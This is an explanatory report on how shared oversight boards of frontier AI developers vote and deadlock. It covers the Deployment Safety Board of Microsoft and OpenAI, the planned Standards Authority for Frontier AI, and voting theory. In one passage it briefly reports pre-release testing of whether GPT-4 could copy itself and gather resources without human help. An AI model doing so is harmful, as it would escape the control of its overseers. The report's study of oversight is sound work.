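# Voting rules and deadlock in oversight boards shared by frontier AI developers

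## What shared oversight boards are and which ones exist or are planned

An oversight board for frontier AI is a committee with a say over how a company trains and releases its most powerful AI systems. Most such boards belong to a single company. A few are designed to be shared by several companies, though most of these have not been set up yet. The companies sharing a board compete with one another, may hold equal numbers of votes, and often have nobody above them to settle a disagreement.

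"Frontier" has no settled boundary. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) uses an earlier scholarly definition: frontier systems are highly capable foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses) that could have dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition tend to use dollar thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, sets two. The computing needed to train the system must cost more than $100 million, and a company that makes the system available to others must have received at least $500 million in revenue from it during the previous year. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds such systems. In practice, the debate over shared boards concerns a handful of these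 companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

### What a board could decide

The decision that gets the most attention is deployment, or whether a finished model may go into use. This usually means use by customers, but it can also mean use inside the company, where a new model may help build its successor. A board could also order a pause in training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Anthropic recently chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

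Withdrawal is more disruptive because people already depend on the product. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. According to TechCentral, Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide overnight and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that Anthropic said had no rules or playbook. A board with the right powers could also order a withdrawal.

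Finally, a board might set safety standards instead of ruling on individual models. These standards would specify which tests a model must pass, which incidents a developer must report, and who counts as a qualified auditor. Deadlock over a standard does less harm than deadlock over a release, at least in the short run, because the old standard (or none) stays in place. When members deadlock over a release, one of them has to hold back a finished and very expensive model until the board decides.

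### How a shared board differs from a company committee and a regulator

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build a system, the ability to check it, and the authority to stop it. It argues that companies currently build systems and make the decisions about them, while outside evaluators can inspect systems and warn about them but cannot stop them.

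A company's own safety committee may have real power to stop work, but the directors who created the committee can usually overrule or dissolve it. A regulator's power comes from statute, applies to companies that never agreed to it, and is backed by penalties. Under the Kill Switch bill, for instance, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

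A shared board sits between the two. Its authority comes from an agreement among the developers, so it binds only those who sign, and no single member can abolish it at will unless the agreement allows that. Rosenbacke and colleagues place such a contract on the second of three levels, above a company publishing who holds its stopping power and below a law. They point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the supervised and became binding by statute only later. Their definition of control includes the power to prevent or interrupt an action while doing so still matters, so a shared board that can only issue advice would not meet it.

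### A six-seat board

Suppose two developers, A and B, create a six-seat board and each appoint three representatives. This is an *equal-seat board*, meaning each participating developer appoints the same number of voting representatives. A has finished a new model and asks the board to approve its release.

The *threshold* is the number or share of votes that a motion needs to pass. If the founders chose a simple majority, A needs four votes, so it has to win over at least one of B's representatives. That may be hard if the companies practise *bloc voting*, in which all representatives of one developer vote the same way. If A's bloc votes for the release and B's votes against it, the result is a *tie*, with three votes on each side, and A's motion falls one vote short.

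A *deadlock* is a state in which no option can reach the threshold, whether or not the votes are tied. Suppose the founders had set the threshold at five, and one of B's representatives sides with A. Four members now want the release and two oppose it. The votes aren't tied, but the board is deadlocked because neither a motion to approve the release nor a motion to forbid it can get five votes.

If the board reaches no decision, the *default outcome* applies. It determines which company has the advantage, even if the seats and voting threshold stay the same. Under a *blocking default*, the model may not be deployed, so B's three representatives can keep A's product off the market by withholding their votes. Under a *permitting default*, A may deploy the model without any votes from B, and B must find extra votes to pass a motion to stop the release.

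The default outcome is often the same as the *status quo*, the situation in force before the vote, but the two can differ. They are the same for A's new model, which is unreleased and stays unreleased under a blocking default. But suppose a model has been on sale for a year under a permission that lapses unless the board renews it. The status quo is that customers are using the model, but the default is blocking, so they lose access if the board fails to agree.

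Each member also has a *stake*, which is what it gains or loses if the motion passes, compared with the default outcome. With a blocking default, A's stake in a motion to release its own model could be a year's revenue, while B's might be close to zero, or negative if the model would take customers from B. With a permitting default, A has almost no stake in the motion, because it can release the model anyway.

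A *quorum* is the minimum attendance needed for a valid vote. If it is four, A's three representatives cannot approve A's model by themselves, but B's three can block any vote by not attending. A *proxy* is authority to vote in an absent member's place. *Recusal* is a member's withdrawal from a vote because of a conflict of interest. On a board this small, if A's representatives must all step aside when the board considers A's model, the only voters left work for A's competitor. A *casting vote*, usually the chair's, decides a tie. If the chair is one of A's three, A wins every three-to-three split, which is why people so often propose independent chairs.

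### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest known case to an oversight board shared by frontier AI developers is the Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI. Other shared bodies are looser or do not exist yet.

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of these bodies. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023 as an industry group for safety research and standards. In the launch statement, *Our purpose*, they promised to set up a charter, funding and governance, with a working group and an executive board to lead the effort, and an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. The advisory board had not yet been set up when the Forum named its executive director in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

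The Forum's member firms lead it and outsiders advise. Little else about its governance is public, and no by-laws seem to have appeared that give the number of seats per company, the voting threshold or the treatment of ties. This may matter less than it would elsewhere, since the Forum's stated work is discussion, joint safety research and the exchange of information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and a member that loses an argument there can still release its model.

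### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger oversight body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms and is funded by the industry and supervised by the government. (He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) The AI body would be backed by the US government and funded by developers. It would test frontier models from any country, whether or not they are openly released, for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

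Under the plan, as TechCentral describes it, technical experts independent of the industry would hold a majority of the board, and the other members would represent industry, government and the open-source community. To give the six-seat board in the example an independent majority without removing anyone, the founders would have to add seven independent members, for a total of thirteen. The seven independents could then decide any question if they all agreed. A three-to-three split between A and B would no longer deadlock the board, though the developers' votes would matter again if the independents split.

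Hassabis's proposal doesn't specify the number of seats, who would appoint the independent members or what threshold would apply. Its timetable implies that if the board couldn't decide, the default would be to permit release at first and to block it later. Developers would initially volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and one that got no answer could presumably release anyway. Once the testing had proved itself, a model would have to pass before deployment in the US market.

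The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, though xAI's Elon Musk was more cautious than the others. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that voluntary compliance yields "only a suggestion, not a standard". He noted that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel banking committee, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

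### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan that grew out of this proposal no longer includes a role for the government, at least for now. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the project's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan.

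The three companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had objected publicly, and that the White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry first.

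李 also gives the fullest list of SAFA's intended tasks: supporting outside testing of models before deployment, writing rules for reporting safety incidents, specifying how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accrediting auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, which might duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Candidates for the leading posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden.

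The reports name possible chairs and chief executives for SAFA, but don't give the number of board members, the division of seats among the founders or the voting threshold. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are also undefined. It is unclear whether the plan still includes Hassabis's independent majority. If the three founders instead split the seats equally, voting would work differently from the two-company example. With three seats each and strict bloc voting, every contested vote in which all nine members took part would end six to three. Ties would be rare, but two developers could regularly outvote the third, including on decisions about the third developer's own model.

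Better-sourced accounts do not support one news aggregator's report that SAFA has formally launched. In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote on 20 October that the leading companies were still "working on different versions" of voluntary self-government, and they mentioned no shared body in operation. An Axios survey of the companies' positions from early December, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), also mentions none and finds "no real enforcement" anywhere.

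Oversight inside each company did advance in those months. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, which quotes the statement. These commitments do not require the companies to vote on one another's models.

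### Who should hold the seats

The main argument for giving developers seats is that rivals who distrust each other can still police each other, because one company's failure could ruin the rest. An opinion article in Live Science, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, compares AI companies to American nuclear operators after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That accident damaged the whole industry, and within the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. AI companies do seem to have a similar motive, but the comparison is weaker on how they would police each other. As the article concedes, nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and the nuclear industry policed itself alongside external oversight.

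People who want independent experts in charge worry about industry funding. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare a developer that funds its own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public governors than industry governors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that this is enough, because conflicts of interest among the public members can shift over time and pull a board away from public priorities, which they call "composition drift". They would allow no industry money for writing safety specifications and would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

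Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the final authority. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the government could block or reverse a deployment under Anthropic's plan, but the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied.

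Anthropic proposes a narrower power than the aviation comparison suggests. Its draft bill, as described in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, would allow a halt only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to bring the case before federal judges. Anthropic is meanwhile helping to build SAFA, which is reasonably consistent with proposing a bill if one sees the contract as a stopgap until a law passes. California's advisers would go further than either the bill or SAFA. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they recommended in November that the state set the baseline standards itself and have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

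Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI developer, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Consistent with that, Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in November in signing an AI safety declaration backed by six governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Antitrust law gives the cartel charge some force against a private board. But giving the board's seats to government would not remove the worry about competition, because David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made much the same complaint about Amodei's legislation. He argued that makers of small custom models cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance as big labs can.

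Meta's Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Huang similarly regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves. Both of their companies signed the White House accord, which is consistent with these views because it asks each signatory to supervise itself.

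Meta's absence would seriously limit any board based on a contract. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside SAFA's first round of assessments, although its standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It remains unexplained how SAFA could apply a standard to a company that had not joined without a law requiring the company to comply.

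## The Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI created the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review their most capable models before release. Unlike the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it has handled real cases. Both companies described it in papers for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, which still seem to be the fullest public accounts of its work.

In *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board approves decisions by either company to deploy a model whose capabilities exceed a certain threshold. Each company therefore had a say over the other's releases. The board did not rule on training. OpenAI could complete a very large training run without asking the board, so a model would come before it only after OpenAI had paid to build the model.

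*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* describes more of the procedure. The two companies set the capability thresholds together, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product. Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Their evidence included adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of its product containing the model, so it could still hold back the product after the board had approved the model.

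OpenAI and Microsoft gave slightly different accounts of how many models the board had reviewed. OpenAI called GPT-4, the language model it announced in March 2023, the first eligible deployment. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process, which dates from 2021, on several frontier models including GPT-4, but neither company named the others. Both statements could be true if the other models came after GPT-4, or if the board also reviewed earlier models that fell below the capability threshold.

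Neither company seems to have published a record of the GPT-4 review, so it is unclear how the representatives voted, or whether they held a formal vote. More is known about the tests that OpenAI ran before the public release. Outside cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at exploiting them. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found that they were ineffective at doing so. OpenAI did not state which results went to the board, though these findings are the kind of evidence Microsoft described.

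The reviews may have been fairly informal at first. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, later said in a deposition that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported her testimony in The Verge's coverage of the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, but didn't specify which safety board she meant.

### The missing charter

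A charter or contract would settle how the DSB votes, but none seems to be public. The Musk trial, which opened in a California federal court in late April 2026, was a likely place for one to surface because it put years of internal papers into evidence. But Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* catalogues the early exhibits, and they came from OpenAI's first years, well before the DSB.

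Those exhibits do show that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had a similar idea from the beginning. In October 2015 he proposed to Musk a "Safety Board", starting with the two of them, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later he suggested by-laws requiring the directors' consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Both plans concerned a body inside the new lab, so they are not evidence of what OpenAI later agreed with Microsoft. Witnesses discussed the DSB in May, but press reports of their testimony describe occasions when the process failed and don't include the board's voting rules.

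The following therefore remain unknown:

- how many representatives each company has, and whether the numbers are equal
- the voting threshold, and whether one company can block a motion by itself
- what happens after a tie, including whether a chair has a casting vote
- the default outcome while the board is undecided
- the quorum, and whether an absent member can vote by proxy
- whether a disputed case goes to somebody else, such as the two chief executives, and how quickly

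The DSB may not have an equal number of members from each company. Both companies call it "joint", but that word could also describe a board with four members from one company and two from the other.

OpenAI's statement that the board "approves" deployments suggests a blocking default, in which a company must wait for approval, but it could also describe a rule that let a company go ahead after a few weeks without an answer, or one that let the chief executives overrule the board.

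### Failures of the review process

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, as part of a new version of its Bing search engine, before the safety board had approved the model. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied the test and then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and the press began asking questions.

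In February 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Microsoft did not mention a GPT-4 test in 2022, though its statement is compatible with one.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's readiness team for artificial general intelligence (usually defined as AI that equals or surpasses people), described the Indian deployment to the court in May 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted the company to have processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, likewise argued that a required safety review has to happen whatever the model.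 The deployment was also one of the reasons OpenAI's directors lost confidence in Altman and briefly dismissed him in November 2023.

The article and the congressional letter both describe the board as OpenAI's own, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft had described it as shared. This may just be loose wording, or OpenAI may have had an internal panel that prepared its side of the joint review. In that case, some of the testimony could be about that panel.

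A separate allegation is that Altman misreported the joint board's decisions. In winter 2022, he told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. It is unclear whether OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval.

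Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified at the trial that the directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. As reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, her testimony did not cover the three enhancements, so that allegation rests on Hagey's reporting for now.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Other coverage of her deposition identifies the board as the deployment safety board.

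None of these accounts involves a tie or a deadlock. This is only weak evidence that the board never had one, since a private split vote would be much harder for outsiders to detect than a chatbot in public use. The accounts do suggest that the rules for bringing a model before the board need as much attention as the rules for voting on it.

### Why a voting rule could not have stopped the India test

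A voting rule has no effect until somebody brings a motion. Suppose the six-seat board from the earlier example belonged to Microsoft and OpenAI, and Microsoft released a model to users without asking the board. Whether approval required four votes or all six would make no difference, because no vote would be held. A blocking default would make the release a breach of the agreement, but users would still have the model until someone noticed and was able to switch it off. A stricter rule could make such releases more likely, because a company that expects a slow or uncertain answer has more reason not to ask.

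Before any vote, someone has to judge whether the model exceeds the capability threshold and whether a limited test counts as deployment. Someone may also have to judge whether an exemption applies, as Altman allegedly told Murati one did. If the company that wants the release makes these judgements, it can keep a case away from the board, perhaps in good faith, since the team running a trial with a small group of users could easily see it as product research.

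OpenAI was also poorly placed to stop Microsoft by technical means. In October 2023 it said that it did not distribute the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models to anyone except Microsoft. A company that has both the weights and its own data centres can run a model without the developer's help. If Microsoft already had the weights in 2022, OpenAI could not have prevented the India test by refusing access. Altman's "second key" could block a deployment only if Microsoft needed OpenAI's cooperation to proceed, and evidently it did not.

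### What each company had at stake in GPT-4

In a formal vote on GPT-4, Microsoft and OpenAI would both have been judging a product they wanted. We don't know whether a deadlock on the board would have blocked deployment or allowed it, so for this comparison we assume it would have blocked it.

As an investor, Microsoft stood to gain from strong GPT-4 sales, which would return its money sooner. Fortune (2023) reported in January on documents from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, under which OpenAI would effectively hand over control to Microsoft until OpenAI had earned enough to repay Microsoft's capital and more. OpenAI also wanted GPT-4 to sell well, because repaying Microsoft would end that control.

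Microsoft licensed GPT-4 from OpenAI and used it in the new Bing. The search engine had already been running on the model for five weeks when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, as Microsoft confirmed in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2023). A refusal by the board would have left Microsoft without the model behind its new search engine. Microsoft was also a supplier to OpenAI, which built its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a successful GPT-4 would probably increase demand for computing.

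The companies were also rivals. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said OpenAI was "going after the same thing as we are", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Microsoft's chatbot and OpenAI's ChatGPT could take users from each other, but Microsoft, unlike an ordinary competitor, would recover part of any loss to ChatGPT through its investment in OpenAI.

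These interests mostly favoured release. Unlike B in the six-seat example, Microsoft and OpenAI each had much to gain from approving GPT-4, whichever of them made the request. A deadlock was therefore less likely than it would be between OpenAI and Google, for example, but the risk that both companies would approve a model too readily was greater. This limits how much the founders of a board for full competitors can learn from the DSB's record.

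OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft against launching the Bing chatbot too early, but Microsoft launched it anyway in February 2023. Soon afterwards the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him, and both companies hurried to reassure the public, as Fortune (2023) describes. OpenAI thus had to help deal with the consequences of a launch it had wanted to delay. It is unknown whether OpenAI raised its warning at the DSB or had enough votes there to block the launch.

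Votes may not have been the main source of influence. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that after Altman's dismissal, Nadella described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them." She took this to mean complete control. Even if the two companies had equal votes on the DSB, OpenAI's representatives would have known how much their company depended on Microsoft's money and computers.

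### Whether the board still exists

Neither company seems to have announced that the DSB has closed, or confirmed that it survived the renegotiation of their partnership in October 2025. Microsoft held a 27% stake in OpenAI after that deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion, the stake was worth about $135 billion.

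According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that advised OpenAI, OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's computing provider. The firm also reports that OpenAI may now develop some products with third parties and release certain models with open weights, which anyone can download. Under the terms in the joint announcement quoted by Willison, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, and an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached it.

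These terms leave open whether the DSB will continue, but they change the companies' incentives on any board that remains. Microsoft still profits when OpenAI's products succeed. OpenAI, however, is now freer to work with other companies, so it has more reason to resent a Microsoft vote on its releases.

OpenAI has meanwhile built its own oversight. Its Safety and Security Committee became an independent committee of the directors in September 2024 (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024) and can delay a release. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) credited its "structured oversight and decision making" to this committee and to a Safety Advisory Group that advises the company's leadership. In an October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to give the committee "an effective approval right" through a contract between its nonprofit and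 its for-profit company.

The committee could do much of what the DSB did for OpenAI's models, without giving Microsoft a vote. But the committee's growth doesn't show that the DSB no longer exists. In October 2023, OpenAI was already planning a new internal safety framework, but it expected to keep the joint board alongside it and warned that both might change. Neither company appears to have clearly described the DSB as a working body since those 2023 papers.

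## How votes are counted: thresholds, equal votes and weighted votes

The Deployment Safety Board's voting threshold is not public. If Microsoft and OpenAI have equal numbers of seats and each votes as a bloc, either company can block a motion under any threshold above half.

On the six-seat board that A and B share, a simple majority takes four votes, a two-thirds supermajority also takes four, and unanimity takes six. Under each of these rules, the two blocs can pass a motion together but neither can pass one alone. The same is true of larger boards if each developer has the same number of seats, s, because a threshold above half is at least s + 1 votes. If the threshold were exactly half, A and B could each pass motions alone, and the board could both approve and forbid the same release.

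The founders could also require *separate consent*, meaning that a majority of each developer's representatives must support a motion. Under strict bloc voting, this has the same effect as unanimity. The rules differ only when a representative votes against the rest of their bloc. If A's three representatives want to release a model, they need one of B's three votes under a simple majority, two under separate consent and all three under unanimity. Representatives whose employer can replace them probably won't vote against their bloc often, so the choice of threshold may matter less on a two-developer board than its founders expect.

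### A board with three developers

Suppose a third developer, C, joins with three seats of its own. Whether two developers can outvote the third now depends on the threshold.

| Rule | Two developers, six seats | Three developers, nine seats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 votes: either developer can block | 5 votes: two developers can outvote the third |
| At least two-thirds | 4 votes: either developer can block | 6 votes: two developers can outvote the third |
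| More than two-thirds | 5 votes: either developer can block | 7 votes: any developer can block |
| Separate consent | 2 votes from each: either developer can block | 2 votes from each: any developer can block |
| Unanimity | 6 votes: any representative can block | 9 votes: any representative can block |

If n developers have equal seats and vote as blocs, each has a veto only when the threshold is above (n − 1)/n of the votes, which is two-thirds for three developers and three-quarters for four. With three developers, requiring "more than" rather than "at least" two-thirds therefore gives each one a veto, although it raises the threshold by only one vote. A founder can lose its veto when the board grows. With a 70% threshold, each of three developers can block a motion. Once a fourth joins, the board has twelve seats and a motion needs nine votes, which any three developers can supply.

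A developer has reasons to want both a low threshold and a high one. If developers A, B and C have equal votes and decide by simple majority, A needs only one rival's support to release a new model, but B and C can vote together to withdraw a model that A already sells. Giving each developer a veto protects A from that vote, but it also lets B or C keep A's next model off the market. The three founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face this choice if they split its seats equally.

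Separate consent and unanimity have different effects when a board has independent members. On the thirteen-seat version of Hassabis's plan, unanimity would give each of the seven independents a veto. With separate consent, a motion might need seven votes out of thirteen plus a majority of each company's representatives, so only a company could block it alone. But the independents could no longer approve or stop anything over a company's objection, which was much of the reason for giving them a majority.

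### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being outvoted

The standard theory of how to choose a threshold comes from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing what the group would vote on. A higher threshold reduces the harm this person can expect from being outvoted, which disappears at unanimity. It also increases the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, steeply so near unanimity, because a member whose vote is indispensable can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the total of these two burdens, and the theory gives no special reason for it to be one-half.

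Suppose C expects a simple majority to cost it $30 million a year from losing votes and $5 million from meetings and delay. Unanimity would remove the $30 million loss but raise the cost of meetings and delay to $20 million. C should then prefer unanimity, which would cost it $20 million a year instead of $35 million. But if unanimity left finished models unused for months, raising its cost to $50 million, C should prefer the simple majority.

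*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) describes how one member held out at NATO, which acts only if all its members accept a decision. In March 2011 France insisted on keeping political control of the Libyan air campaign outside the alliance, and Turkey responded by blocking NATO's operational planning. A developer with a veto could similarly delay a rival's safe model to win a concession on another issue.

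The same theory can justify different thresholds for different decisions. A board might let a small majority order an emergency pause, where delay is dangerous, but require near-unanimity to change its own charter. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that international bodies also vary their thresholds, usually applying the strictest rules to money, security and amendments. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for instance, requires 85% of votes to amend its articles or change members' quotas. Forethought calls the overview a rough note and says much of it came from conversations with language models, so it is a better guide to the general pattern than to any one treaty.

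Buchanan and Tullock count only costs to members. If A and B both approve a dangerous model, neither has been outvoted, and the calculation leaves out the harm to the public. Critics such as the political scientist Douglas Rae also objected that members can suffer when a group fails to act. Unanimity protects B from a decision it dislikes, but A then can't release its model. Rae had shown in 1969 that someone equally likely to favour or oppose each motion gets their way most often under simple majority. Equal likelihood is a better assumption for a citizen in a large assembly than for a developer whose rivals may reliably oppose its releases.

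### Unequal members and weak enforcement

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) applies this reasoning to members that differ from one another. In Forethought's summary, the threshold should depend on the same two costs, on how unequally members gain or lose from collective decisions, and on how much they value the future. Members that resemble each other can accept a lower threshold because a majority is less likely to want something that badly hurts the minority. Patient members can too, presumably because they expect to win later votes. Frontier developers don't fit either description very well. Some release open weights and others sell access, their revenues differ enormously, and one of them may lose its lead if it is delayed by a few months.

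Posner and Sykes find all existing voting systems unsatisfactory. They suggest quadratic voting, in which the price of votes is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Members with larger stakes buy more votes, but the rising price discourages them from buying control. They concede that the idea may be too unusual to adopt soon. A safety board would also have to explain to the public why a developer could pay for votes on its own model.

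The choice of voting rule also depends on whether decisions can be enforced. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) models a group of countries with no outside authority to enforce decisions. An outvoted country can ignore the result, so a voting rule works only if members would rather comply than damage the organisation. In this model, unanimity is the best rule over a wide range of conditions, because a country that could have vetoed a decision has little reason to defy it. Majority rule becomes more workable when members are patient, often agree and make many decisions together, because each member then has more to lose if cooperation breaks down.

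A shared board would judge perhaps a few frontier models a year, which in this theory favours unanimity. Companies have one advantage over countries, because a court can enforce a contract between them. But enforcement takes time, and the GPT-4 test in India showed that one partner can give users access to a model before the other knows.

High thresholds can make it harder for organisations to act. Sommerer and Tallberg measured the annual policy output of 20 international organisations between 1980 and 2015 and found that divided preferences reduced output more under demanding decision rules. In a survey of about 1,000 delegates, which Forethought also summarises, respondents rated organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. Neither result shows that the extra decisions made under lower thresholds were good ones, and low output could be a sign of success for a board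 that exists partly to stop releases.

### Unanimity and mistaken approvals

Unanimity has a different weakness when members want the same thing but have seen different evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that requiring a unanimous vote to convict can lead juries to convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones than a lower threshold would. The argument carries over to a board voting on a release. Requiring unanimous approval could lead the board to approve more dangerous models and block more safe ones, even though one might expect the rule to make it more cautious.

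Suppose six representatives all want to release safe models and block dangerous ones, and consider the two mistakes equally bad. Before testing, the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each representative privately sees one test result, which is right 70% of the time, and approval must be unanimous. If one representative sees a worrying result, her vote changes the outcome only if the other five all approve. If those five vote according to their own results, their approval means that five of the six tests were reassuring. The model is then probably safe, so she should approve it despite her own result.

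The others can reason in the same way, but if everybody approved regardless of the evidence, she could learn nothing from their approvals. In the stable outcome, representatives with reassuring results approve, and those with worrying results approve some of the time (65% with these numbers). The table compares the resulting mistakes with those of a simple majority, under which no representative gains by voting against her own evidence.

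| Rule and behaviour | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Four votes of six, all vote on their own evidence | 7% | 26% |
| Unanimity, all vote on their own evidence | Under 0.1% | 88% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 19% | 48% |

Strategic voting makes the board much less cautious than its founders intended, yet the board still blocks nearly half the safe models. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also proved that as a jury grows, both kinds of mistake become vanishingly rare under a fixed supermajority rule, but not under unanimity.

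The outcome depends on how members weigh releasing a dangerous model against blocking a safe one. Five reassuring results and one worrying one make the model about 30 times as likely to be safe as dangerous. A representative who thinks the first mistake is more than 30 times as bad as the second will still vote against release. Someone worried about a catastrophe could easily hold that view, and if all six representatives did, one worrying result would be enough to block release under a unanimity rule.

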